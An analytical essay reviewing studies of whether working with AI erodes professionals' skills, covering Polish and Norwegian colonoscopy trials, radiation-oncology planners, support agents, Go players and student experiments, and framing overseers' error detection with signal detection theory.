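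The case is limited evidence because the 2018 paper relied mainly on interviews with three people who had used both systems, and it did not test their skills. The staff also recovered by studying the regulations, taking courses, working out the old program's logic from its past reports and writing manuals. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial, though he felt that complacency had caught his team off guard.

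### Surgical trainees and the robot

Trainee surgeons traditionally learn by taking on more and more of an operation. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls the instruments from a console and needs much less hands-on help. Matt Beane spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five sites and interviewed surgeons at 13 leading teaching hospitals. He reports in *Shadow Learning* (2018) that the usual way of learning worked well in open surgery, but robots greatly limited trainees' part in the work. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

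A few trainees became competent anyway, by specialising early, practising away from the operating table and operating with less supervision than the rules intended. The case shows that a technology can reduce the supply of new experts without affecting today's, though it isn't about AI direction, because the robot gave nobody instructions. Bainbridge raised the same worry about automated plants, where the first supervisors had run the process by hand but later ones would not have.

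### Judging without doing

These pilots, accountants and surgeons had mostly stopped doing something themselves, whereas overseers have to judge what someone or something else has done. If judging is a separate skill, people could keep it after losing the ability to do the work. Tatel left recognition tests out of the meta-analysis because recognising correct performance doesn't prove that a person can produce it. By the same reasoning, someone who can no longer produce it may still recognise it.

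A music critic who can't play the violin can still tell a fine performance from a dull one after listening to thousands of both. The critic gets constant practice at judging and can hear nearly everything that matters. But the critic may not know why a passage went wrong or how the violinist could fix it.

A retired surgeon watching a video of an operation would probably still spot a cut in the wrong place long after her own hands had slowed. But her judgment becomes less reliable over time, because techniques change and she no longer finds out how patients fare after the operations she judges.

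An editor who never writes can find a hole in an argument because the argument is on the page. But an invented quotation may look just like a real one. A reporter who had made the phone call would know the difference. In this kind of work, people get the information they need to check the result by doing the job, so the editor would have to redo part of the reporting to check the quotation.

Rousse and Scapini expect more experts to supervise work that they can't do themselves. They describe how the eight-year-old daughter of one of them made a song with AI tools in an afternoon, and argue that she did learn to tell when the lyrics captured what she wanted to express. But she was comparing the song with her own intentions, which she knew better than anyone. A nurse has to compare an alert with a patient's condition, and she can't tell by good taste whether he has an infection. Rousse and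 Scapini also warn that AI may eliminate the junior jobs in which people learn to judge.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic suggests that doing the work helps people learn to judge it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. The experiment tested what people learned from one new task, so it doesn't show whether experienced engineers lose an ability they already have.

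People can probably stay able to check work they no longer do themselves if they judge many varied cases, find out whether they were right, and can see what matters in the result or go and look for it. They are unlikely to keep that ability where a wrong answer looks right until someone reworks it. The accountants were in that position, because a wrong depreciation figure looks as plausible as a correct one to anyone who can't calculate it. Rare errors make this worse, because checkers get little practice at recognising them. Skill at spotting things by eye may also erode. After Polish doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it.

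The critic and the editor practise reviewing, so their examples are reassuring about people who review an AI's work, but less so about people who follow an AI's instructions. A nurse who draws blood as soon as the alert appears is in the opposite position from the critic, because she does the work without judging. The third premise is most plausible for nurses like her. A nurse who first examines the patient and decides for herself whether he looks septic, and later reads the test result, follows the same instruction but still practises the skill that oversight needs.

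## Do experts who work with AI get worse without it?

Suppose a doctor uses AI for a year and then works without it for a day. To tell whether the AI has harmed her skill, we would need to know how well she would have done with the same patients if she had never used AI. Nobody can observe this for a single doctor, but researchers can estimate it for a group.

### The skilling effect

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this difference the *skilling effect*. At time t, it is

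λ_t = (1/N) Σ [Y_it(AI until t, none at t) − Y_it(never any AI)]

where N is the number of decision-makers, the sum runs over all of them, and Y_it is the outcome for the patient whom decision-maker i sees at time t. Both terms describe unaided work at the same moment, and only the history differs. If higher outcomes are better, a negative value suggests deskilling and a positive one suggests that people learned from the AI.

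Most studies compare people's unaided performance before and after they used AI, which gives the skilling effect only if nothing else that affects performance changed in between. Suppose doctors find growths in 30 percent of patients before the AI arrives and in 31 percent a year later, with the AI switched off. Over the same year, similar doctors who never had the AI go from 30 to 34 percent because they gained experience. The before-and-after comparison shows a gain of one percentage point, but the skilling effect is a loss of three. The comparison can also show a loss when the doctors are as skilled as before, for example if the patients in the second year are younger and have fewer growths.

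The doctors in this example learned less than they would have without the AI, but they did not lose any skill they already had. Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that when people who check facts with AI do worse than a comparison group, this doesn't prove that anyone has declined. A negative skilling effect can therefore mean deskilling or missed learning, and researchers need an earlier measurement to tell which.

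Wang and Baiocchi separate the skilling effect from the *habituation effect*, the change in how well people work with the AI as they get used to it. A doctor may come to trust the AI too much and still perform as well as before without it.

They also propose a trial to measure both. It randomly assigns doctors to always have the AI, never have it, start using it at staggered dates, or stop using it at staggered dates. On each date, the researchers compare doctors who have just lost the AI with doctors who have never had it. Both groups are working unaided at the same time, so a change in the season or the patients affects them equally. But the trial needs many doctors, because each starting or stopping date requires its own group. Such designs are far from standard. Of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with the possibility that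 people change as they keep using the algorithm.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence about experts comes from a before-and-after comparison in colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of procedures in which they find at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI programs can mark possible growths on the screen, but the doctor decides what to do about them, so this is AI advice, not AI direction.

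Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The date determined whether the program was on or off, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months or so before the program arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the program arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

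The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided procedures before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 afterwards. As proportions, these are p₁ = 0.284 and p₂ = 0.224, a difference of −0.0605. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance, is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/795 + p₂(1 − p₂)/648] = √(0.000256 + 0.000268) = 0.0229

The detection rate fell by about 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points (the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation treats the 1,443 procedures as independent when only 19 doctors performed them. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors and for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

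Most of the doctors found adenomas at a lower rate afterwards, but the size of the drop varied widely. The five women's rate fell 15 percentage points, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. If the women's rate had not changed, the overall drop would have been about two points instead of six. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

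A doctor quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". Others doubted that AI had caused the drop.

### Other explanations for the drop

The patients in the two periods differed. More of the later patients were men (45 percent, up from 38) and more had sedation, both of which would normally raise the detection rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower it. The doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 percent of younger ones. At those rates, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points for age alone to explain a six-point drop in detection, and the actual shift was much smaller.

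Unrecorded differences between the earlier and later patients are harder to rule out. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and those people may have been less likely to have adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some such differences probably remain. She also finds it unclear whether the later patients who had a procedure without AI were chosen at random.

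The suspension may also have changed the doctors' work. The centres did 1,382 procedures in the second period, counting those with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who thinks the heavier workload might be responsible. Doctors in a hurry may spend less time examining the bowel as they withdraw the camera, and so find less. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no data on withdrawal time.

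Critics also point out that none of the study's other outcomes fell significantly. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

| Outcome of unaided procedures | Before AI | After AI | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
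| Advanced adenomas per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 | +0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Found cancer | 6 patients | 8 patients | not significant |

This criticism is weaker than it looks. The number of adenomas per procedure fell by 20 percent, almost the same relative drop as in the detection rate, but this number varies so much between patients that the study was too small to confirm the fall. Advanced adenomas are rare, so if the doctors had found a fifth fewer of them, the rate would have dropped by only about 0.013, well inside the interval. The study therefore can't show whether the doctors missed more of the dangerous growths.

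The results with AI give a better reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 patients, no better than their unaided rate in the first. An earlier randomised trial found that the same program raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, doctors whose skills were intact would have found adenomas in about 21 percent of these patients without it, close to the 22.4 percent they found in the procedures done without AI. On this reading, unaided detection fell because the patients were different, and the doctors were as skilled as before.

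Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors who work unaided in those trials also use AI on other days and may have got worse. Both interpretations fit the same data. To choose between them, we would need to know how doctors without any access to AI did with similar patients in early 2022, and the study had no such group.

Budzyń and two co-authors later replied to several letters in the journal. They called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials designed with close attention to control conditions and changes in skill over time. They didn't discuss withdrawal times or the mix of patients, which the original article had listed as limitations.

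### Lost skill or lost effort

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. The study would then be as much evidence that relying on AI erodes motivation as that it erodes skill.

The timing supports this kind of explanation. In the research on skill decay, large losses took months without any practice. The Polish doctors had decades of experience, and during the second period, which lasted about three months, they still did 47 percent of their procedures without AI. It would be surprising if such a short, partial break had weakened their ability to recognise an adenoma. Attention can change much faster. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms, X-ray images of the breast,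 detected less when they expected AI support.

A third possibility is that the doctors tried as hard as before but looked in a different way. In another experiment, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was on. If doctors learn to wait for the program's marker to appear, they may keep that habit when the program is off. In one of the letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change, which they call "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues don't think this is harmful in itself, so long as hospitals make sure that doctors can still manage when the AI is absent or wrong.

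Withdrawal times would help to separate these explanations. If doctors spent less time looking, they had probably become less careful or busier. If they spent as long and still found less, they were probably searching less effectively. Researchers could also pay doctors for each adenoma they find in recorded videos. Doctors who had only stopped making the effort should do as well as before, while those who had lost the skill should do worse.

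The answer affects what a hospital should do. Practice without AI might restore a skill or a habit of looking, but it wouldn't much help a doctor who can still recognize adenomas but no longer searches carefully for them.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more.

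| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 for the experienced doctors (interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for the others (0.79 to 1.34). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside both intervals, so the Norwegian results count against a lasting decline of that size. They don't rule out a smaller one, since the lower end of the interval for the experienced doctors corresponds to a fall from 28 to about 23 percent.

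Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The harm may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change in attention or effort better than a loss of skill. But that would not help a hospital that keeps using AI, since its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

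Another likely reason for the difference is that the experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been reluctant to use it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. The measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, the ones AI mostly helps to find.

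The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because these doctors were still learning. Their final phase came an average of about 17 months after their first, and we might expect them to have improved by then even without AI. So although they did no worse, they could have learned less than they would have without it. We can't tell from this trial, because it had no group that never used AI and some of these doctors did fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase.

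A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed 4,712 patients over three years at a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could mask some harm from AI.

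A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), questions whether the detection rate is the right measure. In the rooms without AI, doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. If so, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while she got worse at finding serious growths. However, the researchers matched the two groups of patients statistically and did not randomise them individually, so sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI.

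The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), describes how the health service for US veterans gave AI to a random selection of its facilities. The detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at 42 facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at 97 facilities without it. The Polish study lacked a control group like this, which shows how much the rate changes on its own. But the researchers did not report how doctors with AI performed when it was off, and they say AI's effect on skill remains undetermined.

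One study found a substantial drop in experts' unaided performance, and two others found none. There is some evidence, though not conclusive, of a temporary effect on doctors who alternate between working with and without AI, but no good evidence yet of a lasting one.

### Engineers learning with AI

Random assignment avoids the problem of changing patients. In the Anthropic experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned software engineers to work with an AI assistant or alone, and those with the assistant scored 17 points lower on a quiz. Trattner adds that the engineers were using a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that they didn't know. The gap therefore reflects missed learning rather than a loss of existing skill.

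Missed learning matters for experts too, because they have to keep learning. Engineers move to new libraries, and nurses start using new drugs and devices. If an AI does the thinking while they learn these, they may keep their old knowledge, but a growing share of their work may involve things they never properly understood. The AI group was weakest at diagnosing errors, which is close to the skill an overseer needs.

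Engineers in the AI group used the assistant in different ways, which seemed to affect how much they learned. Trattner warns against treating this as proven. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, as the participants did in Liu and colleagues' experiments on persistence, and those who asked it for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The engineers also took the quiz soon after the task, so the results can't show whether the gap would have closed after another week of work with the library.

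Trattner's review of other experiments suggests that the effect depends on the task and the kind of help. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse afterwards than students who had practised without it, but a version of the AI designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. In another experiment, people who had AI help with a series of decisions benefited from it and showed no loss of skill afterwards. None of these participants were experts in the task.

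### A year in radiation oncology

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to follow experts over many months as they adopted an AI system. It took place at a North American hospital system that treats cancer with radiation. The AI, called RadPlan in the paper, drafts a plan that sets how much radiation each part of the body will receive, and staff then review and adjust the draft. The 42 participants included 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans. Over the first year of routine use, the researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which participants explained their thinking as they worked.

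With RadPlan, planning was 15 percent faster and the plans were slightly better by the hospital's own measures. But one dosimetrist who used to prepare three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. She told the researchers that she might be skipping some of her "usual tinkering". A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He said he used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now this happened less often.

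By the ninth month, at least three of the dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. The researchers then asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI during a workshop. They managed it, but it took longer than it used to.

The strongest part of this evidence comes from researchers' observations of people at work. A dosimetrist who prepares fewer plans of her own gets less practice, however she feels about it, and the argument that AI erodes skill begins with that loss of practice. The interviews also provide information that a detection rate could not. Several experienced staff said they trusted RadPlan in routine cases but were more careful in unusual ones, and one oncologist ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. If these accounts are accurate, experienced staff's judgment may have held up best in the cases where patients most needed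 it. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted the AI even in complex cases.

Interviews can't show whether people lost skill, or how much, because people are poor judges of their own ability. Someone who gets instant drafts from an AI may feel slow without it even if she works as fast as she did before, and someone else may decline without noticing. The dosimetrist who said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without RadPlan may have been right only because faster planning had brought in more patients. The study also had no comparison group, and the workshop exercise was informal and involved very few people.

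The researchers may also have influenced the answers. They write that early comments from staff "confirmed our hypothesis", and workshop participants heard colleagues describe the problem before describing it themselves. After one such exchange, participants recalled near-misses they had never connected with a loss of skill. Those near-misses may have been real signs of lost skill, or participants may have been fitting old memories to a new explanation.

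Some of the staff took steps to keep up their skills. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another ran a weekly bet on who could come closest to predicting RadPlan's plan. Both habits could have produced data on skill decline, which the study lacks. Before introducing RadPlan, the hospital could have timed staff making a few plans by hand and had independent specialists grade the plans. By repeating the test every month, it could have known by the end of the year whose skills had declined.

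## When people keep or gain skill while following AI

Some people get better at their work by following an AI's suggestions, and they keep some of that improvement when they work without it. These cases are the strongest evidence against the third premise of the erosion argument, that following instructions displaces the practice that maintains tacit skill.

### Support agents without their suggestions

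*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. An AI system built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, monitored each chat and suggested replies. Its developers had trained it on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The suggestions were advice that agents could edit or ignore, and on average they followed 38 percent of them.

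The company introduced the system gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two trainers. Members of the same team therefore got the AI at different times, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who didn't. The AI raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent. The least skilled fifth gained 36 percent. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents with the AI did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

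These figures describe work done with the AI's help. The evidence about skill comes from unplanned outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. Such outages are a good test of unaided performance because agents couldn't prepare for them and managers couldn't reserve the AI for difficult customers. The agents were also doing their normal job rather than taking a test at the end of an experiment.

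During outages, agents finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than they had before they first used the AI. Those who had used it for three months were much faster than before, but those who had used it for only one month were not. General experience on the job doesn't seem to explain this, because agents who had ignored most suggestions in their first month were gaining experience too, and they got no faster during outages. The improvement came from the agents who had followed the AI closely, which is almost the opposite of what the third premise implies. However, agents chose how closely to follow the AI, so those who followed it closely may have been keener to learn.

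The size of the improvement during outages is a little suspicious. When the AI was working, chats were only 10 to 15 percent shorter than before, and it's hard to see why agents would be faster without help than with it. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the customers who wrote in during them may have had easier problems. The data also covered only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem, and in research on skill decay, people kept their speed longer than their accuracy. An outage of a few hours also can't show how well agents would do after a month without the AI.

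Support agents are also an imperfect stand-in for experts. Agents who were still learning the job got most of the benefit, and what they learned from the AI was largely what the best agents already did. The best agents had little to gain, yet they followed more of its suggestions over time, even though their chats got slightly worse. An experienced nurse is more like the best agents than the newcomers. The agents also kept getting practice, since even on ordinary days the system offered no suggestion in 30 to 40 percent of chats.

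### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go improved after AI overtook them. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. For the next 19 months, professionals could study the moves such programs made but not the analysis behind them. Then a free program called Leela Zero appeared, followed by study tools that showed which moves the program was considering, how likely each was to win, and how the program would respond to any alternative.

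Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. For each position, they had Leela Zero choose a move and then calculated

Δ = V(after the AI's move) − V(after the player's move)

where V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the AI's move would leave the player with a 60 percent chance and the player's own move leaves 56 percent, Δ is 4 points. The average was 3.5 points, and a smaller gap means better play.

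The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but fell markedly once the study tools arrived. The comparison group was players doing South Korea's compulsory military service, who had little free time and no powerful computer. They did not improve. Relative to them, players with access to the tools reduced their gap by 0.28 points per move over the first 50 moves of a game. Military service probably doesn't explain the difference, since players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, chose moves about as good as everyone else's.

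Players can make better moves without having better judgment. A player who makes the program's move gets a gap of zero, whether or not they understand it, so memorising the AI's openings would be enough to improve the score. The results partly fit this explanation. All of the visible improvement came early in the game, when familiar positions recur, and there was none between moves 51 and 140, when games have less in common. Shin and colleagues also describe a 13-year-old professional who secretly used a program in an online match in 2020. Her average gap was 1.02 points in that match, where the better moves were the program's, and 2.35 in her others.

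A later study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), examined 5.8 million Go moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that moves nobody had played before became more common after superhuman programs arrived. These new moves were associated with better play. However, the first person to copy a surprising AI move would also count as original, so novelty doesn't rule out imitation. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that briefly summarises the Go research, nevertheless takes this result as a sign that AI helped players devise unexplored strategies. It also cites another Go study, in which younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Professionals probably memorised some openings and learned new principles from others.

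Go is therefore good evidence that experts can learn from an AI, but weaker evidence that they would keep their skill while following its instructions, because players never do that in an honest game. They use the programs to learn and to review their games, but make about a hundred decisions alone in each game. By contrast, a nurse who follows sepsis alerts gets the instruction while treating the patient, and may never have to decide about a similar patient without an alert.

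### Students with a chatbot or a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of AI help in an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment involved about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that would give them answers, a second used a version that gave hints but not answers, and a third practised without AI. All the students then took an exam unaided.

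| AI used in practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor that gave hints | +127% | no significant difference |

Students with the tutor scored far higher during practice than those who practised on their own, but did no better in the exam. The experiment therefore shows that designers can prevent a loss, not that the tutor built extra skill. The material was new to the students, so the chatbot kept them from learning it rather than deskilling them. They may not have noticed, as Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

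An unrestricted chatbot doesn't always harm learning. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Those who had an ordinary AI tool scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on later tests taken without it, which would put the average AI user ahead of about 61 percent of the other students. The advantage was still there a week later. It was larger among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts than among those who had asked it to write for them, though the students chose how to use it.

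### Letters, decisions and puzzles

In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters unaided than people who had practised without it. They also did better than people who had received feedback from human editors or searched Google for examples and tips. Lay forecasters had predicted that the tool would impair learning.

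In a third experiment, people who only read an AI-generated cover letter did as well as those who had practised with the tool. Lira and colleagues conclude that people may learn from the AI's examples, and they call their findings an "existence proof" that AI can improve learning. That modest claim is appropriate, because cover letters are short and conventional, and writing one is much easier than judging whether a patient has sepsis.

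AI help may also leave skill unchanged. In the experiment on a series of decisions that Trattner reviews, Karny and colleagues (2024) detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting learning once the AI's help was gone. If skill did stay the same, a trainee would have learned nothing from the practice, but an expert would still have the skill they started with, which would be enough to contradict the third premise. However, failing to detect a change does not rule one out, which would take a study large enough to find any change that matters.

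Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of AI use affects learning in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They had 124 adults solve puzzles by putting six objects in order using five logical clues. Participants worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In one condition, they got no help. In the other two, they could ask a simulated AI to reveal the correct position of one object, for a deduction of either 0.1 or 0.18 points from the one point they earned for each solved puzzle.

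| Condition | Average number of requests | Gain in correct objects per minute, first phase to last | Time per puzzle in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive hints | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap hints | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

All three groups improved, and those with cheap hints improved least. But the differences in hint requests and in improvement were at best of borderline statistical significance. The clearest result is that people who were given cheap hints were slower afterwards, though no less accurate.

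The researchers also measured the share of time on each puzzle that people spent working before they asked for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more. One extra minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers in the last phase. The number of requests predicted nothing once the researchers accounted for initial ability. This suggests that people can ask for help often and still learn if they think first. However, people chose when to ask, and 33 of the 82 who could get hints never did. More determined people may both think for longer and learn more. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a similar link in two problem-solving studies but also could not establish its cause.

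### Four conditions and their exceptions

None of these studies followed experts who acted on AI instructions for months and then tested them without the AI, so the third premise could still hold for a nurse under a strict sepsis protocol. But the studies do show that following an AI doesn't always reduce people's skill. They also suggest four factors that could determine whether people gain or lose skill, though each has exceptions: whether they are novices or experts, whether they get feedback on errors, whether they attempt the task before seeing the AI's answer, and whether they learn the reasons for that answer.

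Among the support agents, novices gained skill and experts didn't, but the Turkish students learned less with the chatbot despite being novices, and the Go professionals improved despite being experts. The hardest result to explain comes from an experiment with 133 patent lawyers, which Riva and colleagues also review. Over three months, an AI drafting assistant improved junior lawyers' work more than senior lawyers' work. On a later task without AI, the seniors who had used it did better than those who hadn't, and the juniors showed no average gain. The seniors may have known enough to see why the AI's wording was better, while the juniors may have accepted it without understanding why. On this view, people gain when the AI has something to teach them and they know enough to understand it. The support software had little to teach the best agents because it had learned from them, whereas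 Leela Zero plays better than any professional.

Feedback could explain why the support agents gained skill and the students with the chatbot did not. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) hypothesizes that an agent who revises a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice. But feedback isn't enough on its own. In the puzzle experiment, everyone saw the correct solution after each puzzle, and people with cheap hints still ended up slower. Feedback isn't always necessary either, since the people who only read a cover letter got none on their own writing. It probably teaches people most when they have a judgment of their own to compare with it. For example, a nurse learns little about her skill from a negative blood test if she never formed an opinion about the patient.

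The puzzle experiment also supports the idea that people should attempt a task first. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* supports it too, describing a study in which students who could get AI help whenever they liked learned less and practised less than other students. Easy help may therefore have weakened their motivation as well as their skill. However, the people who read a finished cover letter learned from it without attempting anything, and the support agents who most closely followed replies suggested during a conversation improved the most.

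The kind of answer the AI gives may explain these exceptions. People can imitate a good letter or reply because most of what makes it good is visible in the text. A hint that an object belongs in third place doesn't show how to work that out. An alert that tells a nurse to draw blood is like the hint, so she will probably learn more if she examines the patient before reading it.

The Go players improved little when they could see only AlphaGo's moves, and much more once they could see a program's evaluations and plans. This may be because people learn more from reasons than from orders, but the new tools also gave players feedback on their own moves and let them test alternatives. The difference between the two periods is also uncertain. In the first period, players outside the military improved by about 0.08 points per move relative to those in it, but the 95 percent interval runs from a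 decline of 0.18 to an improvement of 0.34, which includes the 0.28-point improvement of the second period.

Support agents are an exception here too, since they learned from suggested replies that came without reasons. The Turkish students could have asked the chatbot to explain its answers, but on average they still learned less. Reasons may help only if people think about them, and some explanations encourage this more than others. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the AI's choice was better than the one a person would probably have made. Trattner reports that people who got these explanations made better decisions on their own immediately afterwards than people who got one-sided explanations.

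In the same experiment, how much people learned was unrelated to how competent or autonomous they felt, and those who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less. Instructions that satisfy the needs in self-determination theory may therefore keep nurses motivated without keeping them skilled. To find out whether the alerts are teaching its nurses anything, a hospital would have to give them cases to judge with the alerts switched off, because it can't find out by asking them.

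## From lost motivation or skill to missed errors

Tests with the AI switched off measure how well people work alone, but overseers usually work with it on and have to notice when it is wrong. The fourth premise of the erosion argument is that noticing errors takes both motivation and skill, so people who lose either will miss more of them.

### Three ways to miss an error

A nurse may follow a false sepsis alert for any of three reasons. She may not make the effort to examine the patient. She may examine him but lack the skill to tell that he has no infection. Or she may suspect that the alert is false but defer to it because she doesn't feel sure enough to object.

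Psychologists study such judgments with *signal detection theory*, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to speak up. Suppose each AI output gives a reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, which we can place on a scale. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but impressions vary, so some correct outputs look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. If we also allow for cases she never examines, her chance of catching an error is

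q × Φ(d′ − c)

- q is the share of cases she really examines.
- d′ ("d-prime") is her ability to tell right from wrong. It is the distance between the average impression from a wrong output and the average from a correct one, in standard deviations.
- c is the evidence she demands before objecting, measured on the same scale from the average correct output.
- Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

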